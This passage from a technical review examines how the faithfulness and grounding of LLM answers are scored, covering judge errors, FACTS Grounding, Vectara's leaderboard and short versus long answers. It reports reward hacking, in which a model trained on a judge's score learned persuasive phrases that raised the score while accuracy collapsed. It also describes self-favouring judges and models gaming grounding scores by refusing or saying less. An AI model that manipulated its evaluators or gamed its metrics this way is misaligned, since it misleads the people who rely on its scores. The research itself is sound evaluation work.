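A score can be wrong because the judge has parametric knowledge too. A judge that has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra may reject "Melbourne" even when the prompt gives it as the right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for this problem. For each question, drawn from one of four datasets, the study used the original reference answer and a false replacement, and a one-sentence reply written to match each. Each judge was given every combination of reference and reply and had to decide whether the two agreed. Half the combinations did,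 so a judge that always answered "incorrect" would be right 50 percent of the time.

The table shows the accuracy of five judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false answer was a random one of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
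| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common mistake was to reject a reply that matched the false reference. They did better when the false reference was plausible, but GPT-4o still scored only 77.1 percent on SciQ. When the replacement answer agreed with a judge's prior knowledge, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the errors were caused by references that conflicted with that knowledge.

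A stronger instruction in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so a newer judge may largely avoid the problem.

An older judge could make a faithful model look unfaithful on counterfactual passages. This could explain some of the low accuracy on PFaithBench's counterfactual questions, but models have similar trouble on tests scored by string matching, which suggests that much of the problem is real.

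Judges can also be too lenient about additions. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, the question asks what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference answer is "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human annotator rejected this, but the judge accepted it. Across 72 answers about jobs, the judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.35 with the human ones, compared with 0.90 for numbers. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in this case, and 0 means no relationship.)

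Ho and colleagues' best judge agreed more closely with human judgments when they left the passage out of its prompt, with the average correlation rising from 0.85 to 0.91. This makes sense when the judge only has to compare two short answers, because the passage adds text that can interfere with the comparison. But checking whether the passage supports something added to an answer requires the passage, so this result doesn't apply to tests of faithfulness.

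Two judges can disagree about the same reply. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, includes a correct answer that Gemini rated 5 and the smaller Gemma 3 12B rated 1 because of its wording. Judges may also favour their own answers, but Ho and colleagues found little sign of this. In 5.8 percent of the cases they checked for Llama 3.1 8B, the model accepted an answer of its own that six other judges all rejected. The figure was less than 1 percent for three other models.

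A judge's score is less trustworthy when developers have trained a model to raise it. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on mathematics problems, using a judge's score as the only reward. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the judge's score kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four judges did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer to 1 percent of the problems largely prevented it.

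### Counting abstentions

Models decline to answer in many different words. When asked where an Egyptian prince's mother was buried, one model in Ho and colleagues' study replied that the provided text "does not mention" it. A search for "unknown" or "I don't know" would miss this reply, though FaithEval's lenient search for "not" would catch it.

That search would also count another reply in the same study as an abstention because it contains "not", even though it gives the correct answer. The question was when the takeover of Enniscorthy, an Irish town, ended. The model wrote that the exact date "is not provided in the context", then worked out from other details that it was 30 April 1916. This matches the reference answer, and both the human annotator and the judge accepted it.

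Evaluators also have to decide how to score abstentions. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions with sufficient context, answers 800 faithfully and 100 unfaithfully, and declines to answer the other 100. Its score is 80 percent if abstentions count as errors, 88.9 percent if they are excluded, and 90 percent if they count as faithful.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* gave models passages from a search and treated "I don't know" as if it were an extra passage, so a model could abstain without losing K-Precision. This choice had a large effect. When the researchers told models to abstain if the passages lacked the answer, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions rose from 81.5 to 96.3 percent. But it also declined 39 percent of the questions for which the search had found the right passage, up from 2 percent. Llama 2 often explained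 why it was declining, in words that were not in the passages, and its K-Precision fell.

### Agreement with human ratings

The same paper compared scoring methods with human ratings in 2023, using replies from Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models and judges are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Annotators rated 1,200 replies for correctness. They also rated 544 replies for faithfulness, after reading the passage that contained the answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each method and the human ratings.

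| Method | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 | – |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | – |
| Inclusion | 0.53 | – |
| Recall | 0.60 | – |
| K-Precision | – | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Exact match accepted only 22 percent of the replies that people considered correct, but it accepted one of the 239 they considered incorrect. The researchers looked at 448 correct replies with an F1 of 0.3 or less and found that about 61 percent gave a fuller answer than the reference.

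The choice of scoring method could reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, a small model trained on that dataset scored 46.6 percent by exact match, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4 percent. GPT-3.5 scored higher by recall, with 58.0 percent to the small model's 54.5. The small model did better on exact match because it had learned to write answers in the style of the references.

Faithfulness was harder to score than correctness. K-Precision matched human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did and much better than GPT-3.5 did. A related measure that also rewards a reply for covering more of the passage correlated slightly negatively with those ratings, since a short faithful answer leaves most of the passage out. Simple accuracy can be misleading here because annotators considered 85.3 percent of the replies fully supported, and a method that called every reply faithful would be right that often.

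More recent judges agree with people more closely, at least about correctness. Ho and colleagues had people label 1,288 short answers to questions that came with a passage. The average correlation with these labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B as a judge. Small judges can be very poor, although model size alone does not explain a judge's reliability. In Balamurali and Cheng's test, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people only 56 percent of the time, and its verdicts were almost uncorrelated with the human ones.

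A crude scoring method can still be good enough for ranking systems, because many errors on single answers cancel out when the scores are averaged. *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between word-overlap scores and human ratings of whole systems on text questions. The reversal on Natural Questions suggests that this works only when systems write answers of similar length and style.

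*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) compared scoring methods on short and long answers to questions from Natural Questions and PopQA, another collection of factual questions. People rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely several methods correlated with those ratings.

| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, rating on a scale | 0.815 | 0.658 |
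| Judge model, yes or no adjusted for confidence | 0.729 | 0.659 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.629 | 0.235 |
| BERTScore | 0.502 | 0.378 |
| Inclusion | 0.457 | 0.388 |
| Exact match | 0.161 | no matches |

ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single words, much like token F1. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so similar words can match. The paper describes the judge's scale as having five points, although the judge is told to give a number from 0 to 5.

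Every method here worked better on short answers, apart from exact match, which never matched a long answer. ROUGE-1's performance dropped the most on long answers. Two long answers can make the same claims in different words, or share most of their words but disagree on the important one. The judge's performance dropped less, presumably because it could recognise paraphrases.

The evidence is limited because the study has only 100 human judgements for each domain, including question answering. If there were 100 ratings for each length, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval for the judge's correlation of about 0.74 to 0.87 on short answers and 0.53 to 0.76 on long ones. All the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, which apparently also served as the judge. It judged well here but poorly in Balamurali and Cheng's test, so the prompt and the mix of answers probably matter a great deal.

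A more basic problem is that the model answered the questions from memory, without a passage, and the raters compared each answer with a reference answer. Malin and colleagues call what they measured faithfulness, but this report calls it correctness. The study therefore suggests that short answers are easier to score against a reference, but does not show that their faithfulness to a context is easier to measure.

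Another task did give the model a context, the transcript of a conversation. The highest correlation on that task was 0.461, for inclusion, and the judge's rating scale reached only 0.232. Human raters still used a reference answer, and some of the questions were barely intelligible. One question was which "time of day" a reporter and some federal workers have in common, and its reference answer was "For the first time".

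Malin and colleagues then trained a statistical model to combine the methods into one score. On answers not used for training, the correlation rose from 0.659 to 0.795 for long answers, but only from 0.815 to 0.820 for short ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few human ratings to divide between training and testing.

### What to report with a score

A faithfulness score is hard for readers to interpret unless they know how the answers were scored. If a judge was used, they need its name and prompt, and whether it was given the passage or only a reference answer. They also need to know how abstentions were scored and how many there were, so that they can recalculate the score under a different rule.

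A score from software or a judge also needs a hand-checked sample. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, compared its judge with people on 3,313 items and found 92.8 percent agreement. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the benchmark also reports Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.793, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65 percent agreement. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people on a different set of 1,994 items. It tested 54 judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also met its standard for agreement. A judge that always rates answers one point too low can have a perfect correlation with people and never agree with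 them.

The sample should be separate from the examples used to write the judge's prompt. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues developed their grading rules on 50 samples and checked them on another 50. On the second set, the judge graded 92 percent of short answers and 94 percent of long ones correctly.

Finally, a score needs an interval. If a share *p* of *n* answers is faithful, the usual 95 percent interval is approximately

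*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 850 faithful answers out of 1,000, the formula gives an interval of 82.8 to 87.2 percent. It assumes the questions are independent, so the true interval is usually wider when many questions share a passage.

The interval does not account for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepted the 850 answers and rejected the other 150, and people check 100 from each group (the counts are invented). They find that 96 of the accepted answers and 10 of the rejected ones are faithful. The corrected estimate is 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.831, or 83.1 percent. The judge's errors raised the score by 1.9 points, almost as much as the 2.2-point sampling margin.

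## How do long-form evaluations measure grounding?

A long answer may make thirty claims, some supported and some not, whereas a short answer makes only one. Evaluators of long answers therefore need a rule for combining the verdicts on individual claims into one score. An answer is fully grounded if the supplied documents support every claim that needs support, but evaluations differ in how much credit they give an answer that falls just short.

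### Counting supported claims or judging the whole answer

Suppose a shop's returns policy reads: "Customers may return unopened items within 30 days. We refund the original payment card within ten working days. Customers may exchange sale items but cannot get a refund for them." A user asks a model to explain the policy, and the model's reply contains five claims.

| Claim | Does the policy support it? |
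|---|---|
| Customers can return unopened items within 30 days | yes |
| Refunds go to the original payment card | yes |
| Refunds take up to ten working days | yes |
| Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded | yes |
| Return postage is free | no |

Some evaluations report the share of claims that the context supports, which is 4/5, or 80 percent. Others fail the whole answer if a single claim lacks support, so this one scores 0. For a context *C* and an answer with claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

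supported share = (number of claims with *C* ⊨ *c*ᵢ) / *n*

whole-answer score = 1 if *C* ⊨ *c*ᵢ for every *i*, and 0 otherwise

The choice between scoring individual claims and scoring whole answers can change how models compare. For example, two models might each write ten answers with five claims apiece. Model A makes one unsupported claim in every answer, while Model B writes eight fully supported answers and two with no supported claims. Both have a supported share of 80 percent, but Model A's whole-answer score is 0 percent and Model B's is 80 percent. Someone who forwards answers to customers without checking them would be better off with Model B.

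A model can raise its supported share by adding more supported claims. If the reply about returns copied five more facts from the policy, its score would rise from 4/5 to 9/10, but it would still make the unsupported claim that postage is free. The share also depends on how the answer is divided into claims. Merging the two claims about refunds lowers it from 4/5 to 3/4. Whole-answer scoring avoids both problems, but it gives an answer with one small error the same score as one that is entirely made up, and a longer answer has more chances to fail.

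### Splitting an answer into claims

The best-known version of claim splitting is FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They had models write biographies, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements that each contain one piece of information) and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Because the models wrote from memory, FActScore measures factuality against Wikipedia.

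*Ragas*, by Es, James and colleagues (2023), applies the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation. A language model lists the statements in an answer and then, in response to a second prompt, judges whether the retrieved passages support each one. The share of supported statements measures grounding because the statements are checked against the retrieved passages rather than Wikipedia.

Checking every claim with a large model is slow and expensive. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained small classifiers to check claims instead, much like the entailment models used on short answers. The best was about as accurate as GPT-4 at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. However, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* points out that specialised classifiers often accept only short documents or cannot do the reasoning that some claims require.

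Splitting can also introduce errors. "It takes ten days" cannot be checked until the splitter replaces "it" with "the refund", just as "25 years old" could not be checked without its question. Splitting can lose the connection between claims, too. If an answer says that sales fell because a factory closed, a splitter might produce "sales fell" and "a factory closed". A source that mentions both events without connecting them supports each claim but not the original sentence.

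### What human annotators mark

Evaluators need human-labelled examples to train and test automatic checkers. RAGTruth, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), contains nearly 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked the exact words that lack support. The responses answer questions, summarise news or turn structured data about businesses into prose. In the example above, an annotator would mark "Return postage is free".

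The annotators also recorded whether each marked span contradicts the source or adds information that isn't in it, and whether the error is obvious or subtle. Marking spans removes the need to decide how to divide the answer, and researchers can use the same labels to count flawed answers or flawed passages. The marking is laborious, though, and the labels apply only to the annotated responses, so scoring a new model requires new annotation or an automatic checker.

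GaRAGe, by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 retrieved passages, and people labeled whether each passage is relevant to its question. Because the labels apply to the passages rather than to a model's answers, they stay useful when a new model appears.

An answer can take every claim from a retrieved passage and still mislead if the passage is about a different product or an earlier year. GaRAGe therefore applies a stricter test, giving credit only for claims that relevant passages support. No model scored above 60 percent on that measure. When none of the passages were relevant, the best model declined to answer only 31 percent of the time, so over-answering is a problem in long answers too.

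### How FACTS Grounding works

FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers launched in December 2024, evaluates whole answers. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine learning competitions, runs the tests and withholds the private prompts so that developers cannot train on them.

Each prompt contains an instruction to use only the supplied document, the document itself, and a request. The documents come from the web and cover areas such as finance, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Contractors wrote the requests for explanations, summaries or rewritten text. In one, a user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who wash windows now. The researchers removed requests that called for creative writing, mathematics or specialist knowledge.

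Each request in the benchmark comes with a document that can help answer it. Unlike FaithEval and PFaithBench, the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model notices missing evidence. It also has no deliberately false documents.

A judge model reads the document, the request and the answer. It rejects the answer if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt, and accepts it otherwise. The original version used three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and averaged the percentages of answers they accepted.

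The researchers tried seven prompt templates for the judges on about 400 answers that people had labeled. The template that worked best for Gemini and GPT-4o makes the judge label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. In the template's example, the context contains only the facts that apples are red and bananas are yellow. The sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is therefore labeled unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" is labeled as not in need of support. So the judge may still check an answer piece by piece, and the benchmark differs from claim splitting mainly in how it combines the results.

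Another template followed the grading prompt from Wei and colleagues' test of short answers. With it, the three judges accepted between 89 and 98 percent of the ungrounded answers. A prompt that works for comparing a name with a reference answer can be almost useless for finding one ungrounded sentence in a long reply.

### The check on vague answers

A model could do well on a test that measured only grounding by saying very little. If a user asked it to explain from an annual report why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. FACTS Grounding therefore has the judges decide whether each answer adequately addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is ineligible and counts as a failure, however well grounded it is.

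In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges agreed. Disqualifying ineligible answers lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The check is probably weak. The researchers tested it on 450 answers with human labels, and the published error rates imply that 150 of these belonged to the class the judges were meant to detect. If that class is the ineligible answers, which fits the small effect on scores, the three judges missed 63, 74 and 81 percent of them. Because all three must agree, the combined check could have caught at most 29 of the 150. It would remove the emptiest answers but let through many that are merely thin.

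### What version 2 changed

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues released version 2 as part of the FACTS Leaderboard. They kept the prompts but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They chose this pair by comparing judges' ratings with human ratings on 320 answers.

They published each judge's accuracy, its precision (the share of accepted answers that people considered grounded) and its recall (the share of grounded answers that it accepted). From these figures it is possible to work out the actual counts. Let *n* be the number of grounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 75.94 percent, so it made 77 errors. Its recall, *R*, was 0.8333 and its precision, *P*, was 0.8571. Adding the grounded answers it rejected to the ungrounded ones it accepted gives:

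(1 − *R*)*n* + *Rn*(1 − *P*)/*P* = 77

This gives *n* = 252, which leaves 68 ungrounded answers. The table shows the counts for the old and new judges, with GPT-5 under both sets of instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Grounded: accepted | Grounded: rejected | Ungrounded: accepted | Ungrounded: rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, v1 | 249 | 3 | 58 | 10 | 95.9% |
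| GPT-4o, v1 | 223 | 29 | 48 | 20 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, v1 | 198 | 54 | 49 | 19 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, v1 | 234 | 18 | 49 | 19 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5, v2 | 183 | 69 | 22 | 46 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, v2 | 210 | 42 | 35 | 33 | 76.6% |

The old judges caught between 10 and 20 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5's improvement came from the new instructions, since it caught only 19 with the old ones. But the new instructions also made it reject 69 grounded answers, up from 18.

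Most of the new judges' rejections were mistakes by the human standard. Human raters considered 42 of the 75 answers rejected by Gemini 2.5 Flash to be grounded, and 69 of the 115 rejected by GPT-5. The human raters may have missed errors in some of these answers, since finding one unsupported detail in a long answer is hard for people too.

Cheng and colleagues chose judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy because a program that accepted every answer would have been right 78.8 percent of the time, more often than either new judge, without catching any ungrounded answers. Macro-F1 calculates F1 separately for the grounded and ungrounded answers and averages the two, so such a program scores about 44 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both scored about 65 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old instructions was within half a point of them, a difference too small to mean much on 320 answers.

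Scores fell because the judges changed. On these same 320 answers, the old judges accepted 85.9 percent on average and the new ones 70.3 percent. Public scores fell by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects developer-reported scores, apparently from the old judges, lists 87.8 percent for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9 percent. Putting both sets of scores on one chart would wrongly suggest that the models had become much worse.

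By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the Kaggle grounding test with 76.17 percent, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a standard correction from medical testing, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can estimate the true share of grounded answers. Let *p* be that share, *S* the proportion of grounded answers the judge accepts, and *f* the proportion of ungrounded answers it accepts. The share of answers that the judge accepts overall, *a*, is then:

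*a* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*S* − *f*)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *S* is 210/252, or 0.833, and *f* is 35/68, or 0.515. If it accepts 70 percent of a model's answers, the estimated share of grounded answers is (0.700 − 0.515) / (0.833 − 0.515), or about 58 percent. With GPT-5's error rates and the same 70 percent acceptance rate, the estimate is about 93 percent. Averaging the two judges' error rates gives an estimate of 78 percent.

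Even the estimate for a single judge is imprecise, because *f* comes from only 68 answers. The 95 percent interval around 58 percent runs from roughly 39 to 77 percent, after accounting for the uncertainty in *f* and *S* and for the test's size of 1,719 prompts. The published scores have much narrower intervals, usually about 2 points either way, but these account only for the choice of prompts, not for the judges' mistakes.

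The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the 320 labeled ones. The published scores cast doubt on the second assumption. With the averaged rates, scores should range from 42 percent for a model with no grounded answers to 78 percent for one whose answers are all grounded. But o3 scored 36.2 percent and o4-mini 29.3 percent. Ineligible answers may account for some of the shortfall, but in version 1 they lowered models' scores by only a few points. The judges must have rejected these two models' answers more often than expected from their error rates on the test set.

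The old judges' accuracy also varied between sets of answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 56 percent of the ungrounded answers among the roughly 400 used to choose the original templates, but 85 percent of those among the 320 used for version 2. The instructions may have differed, and newer models may also make subtler mistakes. It is safer to use the method described earlier for short answers, where people check a sample of each model's accepted and rejected answers, so that the judge's error rates are measured on answers from the model being scored.

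If the error rates did hold for every model, the judges' errors would shrink the gaps between models but leave the ranking unchanged. The judges accept 78 percent of grounded answers and 42 percent of ungrounded ones, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 3.6 points. The measured gap of 4.6 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would then correspond to a true gap of almost 13 points. If one of the judges favours Gemini's writing, however, the true gap could be smaller than the measured one.

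### Do judges favour some kinds of answers?

There is some evidence that judges favour their own answers. In the original FACTS Grounding results, the three judges rated their own outputs 3.23 percent higher on average than other models' outputs. FACTS Grounding therefore averages the verdicts of judges from different companies. With two judges, a bias of that size in one of them would move a model's score by about 1.6 points. Anthropic's and xAI's models have had no judge from their own company since version 2 dropped Claude as a judge.

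The judges differed much more in strictness. On the public prompts, before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2 percent of o1-preview's answers and GPT-4o accepted 50.1 percent. However, combining the rankings from each judge and each set of prompts gave the same order of models as averaging the scores. Strictness therefore affects the models' scores more than their ranking.

Judges can also prefer an answer because it is longer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the longer version in 91.3 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7 percent. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that features such as invented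 citations can also sway a judge. Both studies are mostly about which answer a judge prefers, and a judge that checks each sentence against a document may be less susceptible. Fake citations are still a particular concern for grounding because they make an unsupported claim look supported.

It is also hard to judge which of two answers is better when they depend on a document. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers to prompts with a context. Depending on the pair, the better answer is the one that rightly declines to answer, is more faithful, is more complete or, if the two are otherwise equal, is more concise. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25 percent of pairs. OpenAI's o1, the best of the judges tested, scored about 55 percent.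 Stronger models have appeared since, but the result shows that reasoning skill alone did not make a model a dependable judge of grounding.

### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It replaced the test set in November 2025 because the top models had similar scores on the old one. The new set has more than 7,700 private articles, compared with 1,000 before, ranging from news stories to passages from technical manuals. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens.

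Each model summarises every article in no more than a fifth of its original length, using only the information in the article. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. As in FACTS Grounding, one verdict covers the whole text.

When a model replies that it can't summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the answer rate, and its chart of the best 25 models included only those that answered at least 95 percent of the time. It also publishes the average summary length, which matters because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make errors.

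At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

These results may not mean that reasoning models are worse at sticking to a source. The models may draw more inferences, against the prompt's instructions, and HHEM may flag inferences that a person would accept. Vectara's announcement doesn't compare HHEM's ratings with human ratings on the new articles, and the company sells HHEM, so independent checks would be valuable.

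*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, another method from researchers connected with the leaderboard. It gives a judge model examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article, including responses from RAGTruth. If several models have confused two people in a news story, these examples prompt the judge to check the next summary for that mistake. The method covers question answering and data-to-text writing as well as summaries. Its main limitation is that it works only for sources with labeled responses, so evaluators cannot apply it to a new collection of documents without first labeling responses to them. The examples may also help less when a newer model makes a kind of mistake that older ones did not.

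The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these hallucination rates for some of the models:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 6.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | DeepSeek | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 11.94% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 16.05% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.44% |
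| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 20.74% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 6.65 percent, but it failed on 25.8 percent of the prompts in FACTS Grounding version 2. False alarms by the FACTS judges could alone account for most of this gap, since the judges rejected an average of 22 percent of the grounded answers in their validation set. The tasks also differ, and FACTS also fails answers that are too vague.

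## Do models that are faithful in short answers stay faithful in long ones?

A model can make unsupported claims at the same rate in both formats and still score much lower on long answers. Many long-form benchmarks count an answer as unfaithful if it contains a single unsupported claim, so an answer with more claims is more likely to fail. It is therefore more useful to compare how models rank on short and long tests than to compare their raw scores, which would be a mistake, but few studies have run both kinds of test on the same models.

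### How length affects the score

If the context supports each of a model's claims with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then it supports all *n* claims in an answer with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Claims in the answer | *p* = 0.98 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% |

By this formula, a model that scores 98 percent on one-claim answers and 67 percent on twenty-claim answers is equally reliable per claim in both. A model that scored 80 percent on both would be far more reliable per claim in its long answers, where the context would support about 98.9 percent of its claims.

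Real errors tend to cluster. A model that mistakes last year's accounts for this year's may get every figure in one answer wrong and make no errors in the next. When errors cluster, more answers can be fully supported even if the share of supported claims stays the same. The next table shows this for 100 answers of 20 claims each, in which 40 of the 2,000 claims (2 percent) lack support.

| Where the 40 unsupported claims fall | Fully supported answers |
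|---|---|
| One each in 40 answers | 60% |
| At random | about 67% |
| Four each in 10 answers | 90% |
| Twenty each in 2 answers | 98% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. If every answer has *n* claims, the share of fully supported answers must be between 1 − *n*(1 − *p*) and *p*.

Results on FACTS Grounding show evidence of clustering. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on the benchmark's public prompts. They had a language model split each answer into claims and check each claim against the source document. The fourth column shows the results of applying the formula above to their figures.

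| Model | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Fully supported answers, if errors were independent | Fully supported answers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 85.2% | 14.2 | 10% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 8.5 | 22% | 47.1% |

Both models did much better than the independence formula predicts. Clustering could explain this, but so could variation in answer length, because shorter answers pass more easily. If half of MiMo-7B's answers had 4.2 claims and half had 24.2, the average would still be 14.2, but the formula would predict a pass rate of 27 percent instead of 10. Wang and colleagues also count a refusal that makes no claims as fully supported, which could also raise the pass rate.

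Longer answers are still unfaithful more often. On RAGTruth, the collection of hand-marked responses, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85 percent in the longest, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). If every claim were equally and independently likely to be wrong, the longest responses would need about six times as many claims as the shortest to produce this difference. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses, which may differ in difficulty as well as length.

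### Other differences between the tests

Tests of short answers often use deliberately difficult passages, while tests of long answers mostly use ordinary documents. A model that tends not to repeat false statements will do badly on ConFiQA, where the passages contradict well-known facts. It may still do well on FACTS Grounding, because ordinary documents such as annual reports seldom contradict such facts. Conversely, a model that copies whatever name it finds in a passage would do well on ConFiQA but might add unsupported details when it writes a summary.

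Long answers also let a model respond to only part of a question. Suppose a customer asks how returns work and who pays the postage, but the shop's policy doesn't mention postage. If a short test asks only about postage, the model must either answer or abstain. In a long answer, it can explain the refund rules and then say that the policy doesn't cover postage. It can also leave postage out, and a judge that checks only for unsupported claims would accept the answer. A model that would invent a reply to the short question might therefore avoid that error in the long answer.

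A model can raise its grounding score considerably by making fewer claims. Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B with a reward for answers in which every claim had support. In one version of the training, its share of fully supported answers rose from 35.0 to 82.3 percent. The average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2, even though the reward penalised answers with little information. If errors were independent, that drop alone would raise the expected share of fully supported answers from 10 to 37 percent. The share of supported claims also rose, from 85.2 to 95.4 percent, so the gain did not come only from shorter answers.

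Other training methods have produced more extreme shortcuts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports results on two sets of questions that require a model to compose an answer rather than assemble it from the sources. After one kind of training, Qwen models declined to answer 44 to 76 percent of these questions. When the training also penalized copying, Qwen3.5-9B declined 94 to 95 percent. With the same penalty, Llama models wrote answers with 56 to 89 percent as many words as before.

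A grounding score therefore needs to come with measures of how much the model said and how often it answered. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) likewise argues for separate measures of faithfulness, correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

Some long-form tests also penalise additions that the context supports. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), models answered public health questions using retrieved guidance. Answers from the medium and large models typically passed the completeness and clarity checks 88 to 97 percent of the time, but even the best model passed the faithfulness check only 64 percent of the time. The paper attributes the failures to answers that included retrieved guidance the question did not call for. A test that checks only whether the context supports each claim would accept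 such guidance, even if it is irrelevant.

### The same models on short and long tasks

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on short and long tasks in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. The paper mainly presents a training method called CANOE, but it includes results for seven leading models of the time that did not receive this training.

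The table below gives their scores on ConFiQA and three tasks with longer answers: summarising news articles (XSum), rewriting text in simpler language (WikiLarge) and answering questions that need a fuller reply (CLAPNQ). ConFiQA uses exact match. In the other three, an answer fails if MiniCheck, a small claim-checking classifier, finds any statement that the context does not support.

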